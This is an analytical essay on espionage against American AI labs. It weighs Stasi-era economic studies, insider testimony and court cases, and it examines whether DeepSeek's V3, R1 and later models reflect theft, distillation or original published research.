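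Some estimates of what victims lose are based on what a thief gained. According to *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a widely circulated claim that cyber theft costs the European Union up to €60 billion in growth relied heavily on the East German study. That study measured how much a poorer country with little access to Western technology benefited from espionage, which gives no basis for calculating how much a rich country loses.

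### How much of this applies to AI

Nobody can repeat the East German analysis for AI, because there is no index of what spies have taken and there are only a few leading labs with a few years of history. Glitz and Meyersson had data on 16 industries over two decades, and their estimates still had wide margins of error.

The pace of the field matters most when comparing these results with AI, because a gain that is large in a slow economy can be minor in a fast one. In the East German economy, a 13.3 percent advantage was worth about eleven years. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, an advantage of the same size in AI is worth about seven weeks. The larger effect for electronics in the 2017 simulation would be worth about three months. The percentages may not be the same in AI. New secrets appear much faster there than they did in East German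 industry, so a thief might gain proportionally more.

Stolen AI secrets also lose their value sooner. In the late 1980s, Stasi evaluators typically graded an item about four months after it arrived. That delay would be too long for a Chinese lab seven months behind. Kao and Tadepalli's results are consistent with this, since victims lost the most revenue in industries that spend little on research, where a stolen technology presumably stays valuable for longer. They note that other explanations also fit this pattern.

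East Germany was under a Western trade embargo, whereas Chinese labs can read American papers and download open-weight models, so one would expect espionage to be less valuable to the Chinese labs. The East German data offer little direct support for this, because espionage helped about as much in industries where East Germany imported relatively freely as in those where it did not. But imports of goods are a poor measure of access to ideas, such as those AI researchers publish.

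East Germany's planned economy made it easy to use stolen material. A state company told the Stasi what it needed, and the Stasi passed on what it found. China's AI companies compete with one another, so an intelligence service with a valuable secret would have to choose which to help, or tell several and risk exposing its source.

The finding about high-quality reports probably applies best to AI, because it fits what people in the field believe about algorithmic secrets. If a small share of stolen items provides most of the benefit, the number of break-ins or terabytes stolen is a poor measure of how much a rival gained.

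The effect on domestic research is harder to apply to Chinese AI labs. East German companies patented less when the Stasi supplied them with more stolen information, perhaps because a planned economy gave them little reason to do their own research as well. A Chinese lab that wants to overtake its American rivals has a strong reason to do both. Still, if its progress depended mainly on stolen methods, one might expect it to produce fewer original ones.

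## Court cases and insider testimony about spies in American AI labs

There are no records like the Stasi's for spying on American AI labs, so the evidence comes from the testimony of people who know the labs and from a few court cases. The testimony is mostly about whether foreign spies have access. The court cases give firmer evidence of what particular people took, but nobody has publicly shown that any of it was used in a working model.

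### Claims that spies are already inside

The most sweeping claim comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies on AI. The brothers who run it, Harris and Harris (2025), wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the leading American labs are all "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. A footnote adds that the labs are "likely penetrated by other powers as well". The brothers had spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, most of them anonymous, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators.

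Three of the interviews directly concern theft. A former defence official with extensive counterintelligence experience judged that China had almost certainly penetrated all the labs, and severely. A former senior intelligence official described non-public cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research, which then became widely accessible to university students in China. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone access and copy the weights of the company's most valuable model. He said the security team and managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months.

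Only the Google story is about a completed theft. It lacks a project, a date or a company that benefited, and "unpublished research" could mean anything from a training recipe to a paper due out the following month. The OpenAI story is about an opportunity for theft. Harris and Harris reason that if they had heard about the flaws, China probably had too. That may be right, but it is not evidence that anyone copied the weights. The defence official may have been relying on classified cases or on long experience of how Chinese intelligence works, and readers cannot tell which.

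Harris and Harris also advise readers to assume that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret the American labs have, and has passed them all on to its leading AI companies, because the secrets are easy to steal. They think the recipients probably include Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, but concede in a footnote that they have no specific information about this. The assumption is probably sensible for somebody designing a secure laboratory, but as a description of what has happened, it fits poorly with how much compute Z.ai and MiniMax still use for research outside their final training runs. Perhaps only the largest companies get the secrets. Even so, Harris and Harris call Chinese labs "genuine contenders, even absent espionage".

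Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Aschenbrenner had said much the same. If they are right, one well-placed insider could matter a great deal. But the example Harris and Harris give is three techniques from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published them for anyone to use. This is good evidence that simple ideas can be valuable, but it does little to show that Chinese labs have to steal them.

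Some of this testimony could be counted twice. Mahmood repeats the joke about "the leading Chinese AI lab", but it goes back to one researcher who spoke to Gladstone, so multiple sources repeating it still amount to one witness.

In October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was 90 percent sure that there were Chinese spies at both companies, according to a Malayalam-language story by the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026). He apparently gave the estimate on the PBD Podcast. He also said that China was able to hack American AI companies and steal their technology. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the month before, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly, according to Huamani, in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

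Coxon knows how freely researchers at both companies talk to one another. He is less likely to know about counterintelligence investigations, which companies don't usually discuss with research staff. His estimate is also less dramatic than it sounds. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a spy, independently of the others. The chance that it employs at least one is then:

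1 − (1 − 1/2000)^5000 ≈ 92%

On average this company would have two or three spies, and they might work in sales, so Coxon's estimate could be right even if China learns very little.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, testified to the House intelligence committee in 2026. His written statement, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, opens with an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which China uses a model stolen from an American lab. Feith said that "pieces" of each part of this scenario had already happened. His evidence about the labs was one conviction, of the Google engineer Leon Ding, and a White House statement about distillation. He called the labs prime targets for foreign intelligence, which does not mean that spies have penetrated all of them.

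Feith also said that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only until Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. But the monopoly lasted another four years after Fuchs gave away the design. Later in his testimony, Feith called computing power "China's principal chokepoint" and noted that Chinese AI companies regularly say so. If he is right, any secrets those companies have obtained have not made up for their shortage of chips.

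### What the witnesses stand to gain

Most of these people have goals that a greater fear of spies would advance. Gladstone sells advice on AI security, and its report repeatedly offers further briefings in person. Feith was arguing for tighter controls on chips and more government protection for labs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned about "$100 million secrets", also wants strict limits on exports of AI chips to China, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. Such limits would hold back some of his company's competitors.

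Coxon has no obvious financial reason to describe Anthropic or OpenAI as leaky. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares there vested, and that he still had equity in OpenAI. But he is campaigning against the race to build more powerful AI, and that race looks more pointless if China gets the results anyway. Still, he also told Axios that people at the labs sometimes showed "excessive paranoia of China", which someone determined to play up the threat would be unlikely to say.

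The companies have reasons to say too little, since a lab that admits to a theft may lose customers and invite regulation. These interests make it risky to treat agreement among the witnesses as confirmation. A witness with an interest can still be right, and people often take up a cause because of what they have seen.

### Four cases

Court files and company statements are more specific. The table follows the best-known cases from access to faster progress.

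| Case | Access | Taking | Use by a rival | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei (Leon) Ding, Google | Yes, as an employee | Yes, a jury found | A start-up in China, with no known product | None shown |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Yes, as an employee | Alleged | None shown | None shown |
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Yes, by an outside hacker | Yes, details of technology | None shown | None shown |
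| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Alleged, by an employee | Unknown | None shown | None shown |

Ding's case is the only one of these in which a court has found espionage for a foreign state. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*. Feith says Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material while secretly building a business in China. Prosecutors said he copied the files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the computers Google builds around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Ding told potential investors in China that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

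He would have had to modify the material heavily. His files were mostly designs for hardware his company did not have, so he would have needed chip designers, a manufacturer and probably several years. The files did not include a finished model he could run. Parts of the material could still have helped an established Chinese chip company, for example by showing which of several designs Google had chosen. There is no public evidence that any such company received it.

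The verdict could not have settled that question, because prosecutors can convict someone of economic espionage without proving that a foreign government benefited. They have to prove that he took trade secrets and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government. Such trials therefore produce good evidence that secrets were taken but very little about whether they were used, even when they were used extensively.

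In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, to his own storage around the time he sold about $7 million of company stock. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. If the allegations are true, they show how easily a trusted engineer can leave with a lab's files. But the case is not evidence that espionage has helped China, because the only rival that xAI accused of benefiting was OpenAI.

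The 2023 breach at OpenAI is potentially more serious because the hacker could read employees' discussions of the company's latest technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had taken details from these discussions, which were on an internal online forum. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Company executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

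A forum like that may contain algorithmic secrets in the form of short, valuable remarks, including remarks about what failed. The breach could therefore have done harm even though no weights were stolen. It counts as a theft of AI secrets, but nobody has shown that a rival state was behind it. The only known assessment of who did it came from OpenAI, which had an interest in the answer, and no one has identified a model that benefited.

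The most recent case began on September 30, 2026, when OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. Executives often use the room for leadership meetings about research and product plans, according to the FBI affidavit in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The company used its own AI models to work out where the device had come from and put a camera in the room. The FBI says the camera recorded an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on October 9.

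Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. Prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the room and had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. They charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The complaint includes no explanation of why he might have wanted the recordings, according to the Associated Press's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance.

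The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said that Alfozan was after OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", which goes further than the complaint. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. It also said that he had planted the device only a few days before staff found it, so it cannot have recorded many meetings. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) reports that the device was a $14 Chinese-made development board. Such boards are sold everywhere, so where this one came from is not evidence of who, if anyone, was behind the bugging.

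### How the labs have responded

The companies act as if the threat is real. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November 2026. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and uses "tented spaces" and turnstiles to close off parts of its offices. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab.

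The labs' security measures cost money and annoy researchers, so they are better evidence of what the companies believe than a press statement would be. But a company can reasonably spend heavily on security without having lost anything. The labs' secrets are also worth much more than they were in 2023, which alone would justify tighter security.

In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" have targeted it and will probably continue to do so. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so Anthropic probably has real cases in mind. Some of these applicants may not be after AI secrets. North Korea, for instance, has placed many remote workers at Western companies under false names, largely to earn their salaries.

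Hackers have also targeted people around the labs. The security company Proofpoint says China-linked hackers impersonated people, including an Anthropic employee, to approach American policy researchers, then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*). The researchers may have known a lot about forthcoming export rules, but they were unlikely to know how to train a frontier model.

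### Two arguments from silence

Four cases in about four years is not many for an industry this important. People disagree about whether this means there has been little theft or that the thieves are good at avoiding detection.

The first inference depends on how many thefts become public, and a theft can stay hidden for several reasons. The victim may not notice. Google did not discover Ding's main copying until the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after it began. A victim that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for over a year. Prosecutors may prefer to watch a suspect than charge him, or may be unable to bring a case without revealing how they know about him. The Harris brothers' intelligence source said that some cases were not public.

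Still, the silence does tell us something. Suppose that a number of spies work in the labs and each has the same independent chance of public exposure by now. The chance that the public would know of none is:

| Spies in the labs | If each has a 5% chance of exposure | If each has a 20% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 64% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 40 | 13% | 0.01% |

The public record is some evidence against mass infiltration but almost none against a few well-placed insiders. Two spies could easily go unnoticed, but forty would probably not all escape exposure, even if each was very good. Ding's conviction means the number of exposures is not quite zero, but one or two exposures support the same conclusion. If algorithmic secrets are as short and valuable as lab researchers believe, a few insiders would be enough to materially accelerate a rival's progress.

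The second inference is that better spies are at work undetected, since the ones we know about were rather clumsy. Ding copied files through his employer's network, and whoever bugged OpenAI's conference room used toilet paper. Splice Today makes a similar argument, saying that to doubt Beijing has agents in the labs is to ignore how states have fought over every earlier strategic technology. The argument is quite strong as far as access is concerned, because China's intelligence services are large, the labs are obvious targets and security has been poor.

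But that argument gets its strength from the history and the motive. The absence of traces adds nothing to it, since we would see no traces whether the spies were excellent or didn't exist. If we count both finding spies and not finding them as confirmation, we are no longer testing the claim.

Using stolen material is also harder to hide than taking it. A stolen method has to reach engineers, who change employers, talk to friends and sometimes publish. The more often Chinese labs use American secrets, the more people know where the secrets came from, and the more likely one of them is to say so publicly. The Chinese government could limit this risk by presenting a stolen idea as a hint from another source or by giving it to very few people, but it would then gain less from the theft.

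### The missing Chinese model

In 2024 a security official at an American lab told a colleague that the lab was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its own had appeared in China. The Washington Times (2024) got the story from Edouard Harris of Gladstone, who had heard it from an insider, so the wording has passed through several people. Harris and his brother were baffled that anyone expected thieves to show off what they had stolen. Edouard Harris said American work was "just being stolen on a routine basis". The State Department, which had worked with Gladstone on its investigation, said that the firm's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

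The brothers were right that the official had no grounds for ruling out theft. A spy service might keep stolen weights for its own use, or hold code that nobody in China could yet adapt. New methods also take months to show up in a finished model. But the official had a point, because if no Chinese model came close in 2024, whatever China had stolen by then had not let it catch up with the leading lab. If foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, as Gladstone's sources had said, the thefts had done surprisingly little to improve the models that Chinese companies were releasing.

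The official's reassurance no longer holds. The host of Stanford FSI's 2026 discussion *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* called recent models from Z.ai and Moonshot "very impressive". In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) wrote that Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro had "incredible benchmarks", though people who tried it had mixed reactions. Someone applying the official's rule might now conclude that China must have stolen something.

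A strong Chinese model is evidence of theft only to the extent that it would have been less likely without theft. Suppose we start with a 50 percent estimate that theft has made a material difference. If a strong Chinese model had a 90 percent chance of appearing with such theft and a 60 percent chance without it, seeing one should raise our estimate only to 60 percent. If the chance without theft was just 10 percent, our estimate should rise to 90 percent. We can't determine from the court cases which scenario is closer to the truth, because that depends on how good Chinese labs are on their own and how much they can learn legally.

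### The cost of suspicion

Much of the suspicion falls on Chinese-born researchers, who make up a large share of the labs' technical staff. Harris and Harris report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people abroad, including some American citizens. According to their intelligence sources, the ministry often starts by threatening the healthcare or careers of relatives in China and can later imprison those relatives. One former official told them that Chinese students at Berkeley panicked during a power cut because they were missing a compulsory check-in with their handlers. He had heard this through a dormitory supervisor and counterintelligence staff. At most, the story shows that China closely monitors its students, not that they steal research.

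The pressure on families may well be real, and those under it are victims as well as security risks. Harris and Harris say that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI, but still want continuous monitoring, background checks that cover where employees' families live, and a way to remove people who fail.

Even an accurate vetting process would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 Chinese-born employees are spies, and that vetting detects 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 52 people, 50 of them innocent. Vetting only Chinese-born employees would also have missed the suspect in the OpenAI case, who is Saudi. Two days after prosecutors unsealed that complaint, Sexton (2026) extended the question to foreign staff in general in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*

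From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also led to failed prosecutions of scientists of Chinese descent. It ended the programme after critics complained of racial bias.

Suspicion meant to stop espionage can also help a rival state. A researcher who leaves an American lab because her colleagues treat her as a spy may well take a job in China and bring her tacit knowledge with her.

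## The DeepSeek models of 2025: theft, copying or original work

Court cases are evidence of what people took from American labs, but judging whether a Chinese lab needed any of it requires looking at Chinese models. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, has published unusually detailed accounts of how it made its models. If it owed much to theft or copying, those models should have strengths that its own research and the public literature don't explain.

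DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, in January 2025. Both are open-weight. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company put V3 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It compared R1 with o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. These scores come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model:

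| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 at mathematics but answered far fewer factual questions correctly. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because, it said, o1 was difficult to access from mainland China.

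Many investors had assumed that a model this good would need more chips than a Chinese company under American export controls could get. DeepSeek seemed to have made one for about $6 million, and it released the model for free. American share prices fell sharply in late January, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

### The methods and where they came from

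V3 contains 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on each token (a word or part of a word). This design is called a mixture of experts. In most of V3's layers, a small router scores groups of weights, the "experts", and sends each token to the eight with the highest scores. Google researchers published large models of this kind in 2017 and 2021. In January 2024 DeepSeek published its own variant, which has many small experts instead of a few big ones, plus some that process every token.

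Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. Developers usually correct this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a number to each expert's score, lowering that number when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused. Its researchers had described this method in a separate paper earlier in 2024.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in May 2024 with V3's predecessor, V2, reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. A model generates each token using two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it has stored for every earlier token. In a long conversation, these take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's method compresses each token's keys and values into one much shorter list, stores that, and expands it when needed.

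Low-precision training saves time. Developers normally store most numbers in a training run in 16 or 32 bits. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the heavy multiplication, which in theory doubles the speed over 16 bits. With so few bits, one unusually large number can make the computer round all the others too crudely, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups. It also found that its chips kept only about 14 bits of precision in running totals, so it moved those totals to more precise storage at regular intervals. Other researchers had published work on 8-bit training for years, but DeepSeek says it was the first to show that the technique worked on an extremely large model. It first tested the technique on two smaller models, whose prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that of ordinary training.

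Some of V3's engineering suits only the chip DeepSeek used, the H800. Nvidia made it for the Chinese market and, to comply with export rules, gave it slower links between chips than the American version has. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code that let the chips keep computing while data moved between them, and they sent each token to experts on at most four machines. A spy in an American lab would have found little code of this kind, because American labs could buy chips with faster links.

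R1's central method is a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It simplifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO usually needs a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. With GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

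*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its "advantage". Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts the weights to increase the group's average of:

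min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*ᵢ) − *βD*

The ratio *ρ*ᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. Raising this average makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. The clip removes the incentive to change the ratio by more than *ε* in one update. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version of itself, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting.

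DeepSeek's researchers published the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1. The author list of *DeepSeek-R1* credits one of them, Junxiao Song, with proposing the algorithm and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics.

DeepSeek applied GRPO to V3's base model, without showing it any worked solutions, to test how far reinforcement learning could go by itself. It rewarded the model only for correct final answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reported that the resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME mathematics test. R1-Zero also learned to check its work and try other approaches.

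R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team cleaned up several thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, with help from human annotators and V3, and used them to start training R1. After a round of reinforcement learning, the team trained the base model on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples generated by an intermediate version of R1, and many of the rest came from V3's training data. The team then ran a final round of reinforcement learning.

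### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek calculated the famous $5.576 million figure for V3 by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers pre-training, post-training and a stage between them that extended the length of text the model could handle. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, since it covers only chip time.

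The cost figure for R1 is $294,000, of which $202,000 went on R1-Zero, $10,000 on creating training examples and $82,000 on R1 itself. This excludes the base model and some preparatory experiments on a smaller model. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the cost of making R1 as $300,000, although the article itself adds about $6 million for the base model.

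Even $6 million is only part of what DeepSeek must have spent. If final training runs used between 9.6% and 22.6% of its research compute, Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI and MiniMax respectively, the research compute for these models cost roughly $26 million to $61 million.

The amount of computing is easier to check than the money. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token. V3's pre-training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

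6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Each chip would have needed to average about 340 trillion operations a second to do this in the pre-training time that DeepSeek reported. That is around a sixth of an H800's advertised peak for 8-bit numbers, so the claim is quite believable.

Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. It calls the o1 figure speculative because it assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. It also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

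If the estimates are right, R1 took a tenth of the compute. Ordinary progress explains some of the difference. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, and if better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, that accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The two models also had different capabilities. GPT-4o handled images and sound as well as text, and OpenAI's models had more factual knowledge. The rest of the gap could come from DeepSeek's efficiency or from error in a very rough estimate. The figures give no particular reason to suspect theft.

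### The accusations and DeepSeek's answers

In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, news outlets reported that OpenAI had found evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not publish the evidence. Later that year, in a report that Mahmood quotes, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create V3 and R1. No court has ruled on whether the alleged distillation was unlawful.

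OpenAI raised the matter again in a memo to the committee in February 2026. Mahmood quotes OpenAI as saying that recent distillation efforts combine synthetic data with large-scale cleaning and a kind of reinforcement learning. That month Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and two other companies of distilling Claude. These later accusations make the earlier ones somewhat more plausible, but they are weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1 more than a year earlier.

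The committee probably relied on what OpenAI told it. If so, the three accusations about V3 and R1 all come from OpenAI. OpenAI is the best-placed source because it can see who uses its service, but it is also a competitor that the release of R1 had just embarrassed.

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply when Nature reviewed its R1 paper. According to Scientific American, the researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, and that they had trained its base model on the web, which contains a lot of AI-generated text. The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the base model's data as ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". DeepSeek said that it had not added any of these answers on purpose.

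DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, not other kinds of answers from those models or anything from other companies' models. DeepSeek has kept its training data private, so nobody outside the company can check the denial. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is fair, but journal referees have to take much of what authors tell them on trust.

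### Stolen weights

Very little evidence suggests that V3 or R1 is a relabeled American model. Weights work only in the architecture they were trained for, and V3's architecture builds on designs that DeepSeek had been publishing for a year.

The factual-knowledge scores are also evidence against the claim that DeepSeek copied GPT-4o's weights, since copying them would have given it GPT-4o's knowledge too. On SimpleQA, V3 answered 24.9% of questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%. V3 did better than GPT-4o on a Chinese version of the test, as we would expect if DeepSeek had trained its own model on more Chinese text.

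OpenAI's accusation makes weight theft less likely. A company that had OpenAI's weights could have generated answers on its own computers, without opening accounts that OpenAI could trace. DeepSeek could in theory have trained its own model on answers generated with stolen weights, but nobody has presented evidence of that.

### Stolen secrets

DeepSeek developed in public most of the methods that made V3 and R1 notable. GRPO, the small experts and the compressed attention all appeared in its papers at least seven months before V3. Nobody has named an American lab that had the attention method first and kept it secret. Such a lab may exist, but anyone who claims that DeepSeek stole the method has to assume it does.

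The papers are less informative about other things a spy might supply, such as the best mixture of training data or a list of ideas that had failed. Somebody at OpenAI might also have told DeepSeek in 2024 that reinforcement learning with simple right-or-wrong rewards works if the base model is good enough and the training runs long enough. DeepSeek's published work would look the same either way.

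We can put a rough limit on how much time the tip would have saved. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it publicly announced that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning and that performance kept improving with more of it. DeepSeek already had GRPO and rule-based rewards. It used an early member of the R1 family in V3's post-training, so it had a working reasoning model before it finished V3 that December. DeepSeek would therefore probably have needed a few months at most to work out the details on its own, and a spy's tip after September could have saved only part of that time. A tip before September could have saved more, though GRPO was already public by then.

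### Distillation

Distillation is the most credible charge. DeepSeek accepts that its base model learned indirectly from OpenAI's answers on the web. This indirect learning could also explain why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which Mahmood takes as a sign of how much OpenAI data the model contained.

However, DeepSeek's base model probably did not pick up o1's reasoning from the web. DeepSeek gives the model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI previewed o1, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. The base model could have picked up step-by-step answers from older models such as GPT-4, but copying o1's reasoning would have required someone to extract it deliberately and add it during post-training.

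We can get some idea of what that would have added by comparing R1-Zero with the finished R1, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked solutions:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often an AI judge prefers the answers) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

If DeepSeek secretly included OpenAI's answers among R1's later training examples, those answers may have made R1 a much more pleasant chatbot. They can't have improved its mathematics much, because R1-Zero was already almost as good at it. This argument assumes that DeepSeek described R1-Zero's training honestly. Outsiders can confirm R1-Zero's scores because DeepSeek released its weights, but they can't tell from the scores how DeepSeek trained the model.

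Distillation could not have spared DeepSeek the expensive part of the work either. V3's post-training, where copied answers would most naturally be used, took 5,000 chip hours, or about 0.2% of the training total. Copied answers would have saved DeepSeek from having people write and check good examples, which can be slow and costly. That might have brought V3 out some weeks earlier or made it better at release.

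### What reproductions can settle

DeepSeek published its recipe, so other laboratories could try it. DeepSeek had also applied the R1-Zero method to a 32-billion-weight model that anyone can download, made by Alibaba, another Chinese company. An outside team can therefore start from a similar point without V3 or its training data.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the Nature referees, told Scientific American he couldn't be 100% sure DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. But he said other labs' replication attempts suggested that DeepSeek's training method was good enough without those examples. He thought the evidence was "now fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning could produce very high performance.

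The reproductions weaken the argument that DeepSeek must have copied o1 because R1's reasoning was so good. If reinforcement learning alone gets similar results elsewhere, R1's quality is no longer evidence of copying. DeepSeek could still have copied o1 as a shortcut, even if it didn't need to. Evidence of suspicious accounts, such as OpenAI says it has, would be just as strong no matter how many labs reproduced the method.

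The reproductions also start from base models trained on web data containing many AI-generated answers, so they can't show how well the method would work on a model trained without them. DeepSeek suggests that the mathematics, code and worked reasoning in its pre-training data gave R1-Zero plausible solutions to choose from. If so, R1 benefited from American models, but so did almost every model trained on the recent web, including American ones.

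When another lab reproduces DeepSeek's results by following its published method, this shows that the method works but gives no evidence about whether DeepSeek stole it. The dates of DeepSeek's earlier papers are much better evidence on that question.

### The 2026 models

DeepSeek has continued to publish new methods, whereas in East Germany espionage seems to have displaced domestic research. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights that can handle a million tokens at once. At that length, it needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored keys and values. Most of this saving comes from two new forms of attention, one of which builds on a method DeepSeek published in 2025.

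DeepSeek also borrowed from others' published work, including Muon, an algorithm for adjusting weights during training. It adapted another published design, which widens the channel carrying information between layers, after finding that the original often made training unstable. Researchers ordinarily build on published work in this way, and doing so doesn't require espionage.

DeepSeek did use distillation to train V4, but from its own models. It trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, still using GRPO, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. DeepSeek judged that V4 trailed the best American models in reasoning by about three to six months.

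On 29 October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that a later DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash 1017, had benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). If the report is correct, DeepSeek was copying answers from an American model in the same year that it published new designs. A lab has good reason to do both, because a better architecture makes a model cheaper to train and run but doesn't supply examples for post-training. DeepSeek's original methods are therefore weak evidence against distillation, and they would still be original if the report were proved.

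## Company logs and government statements on copying through model access

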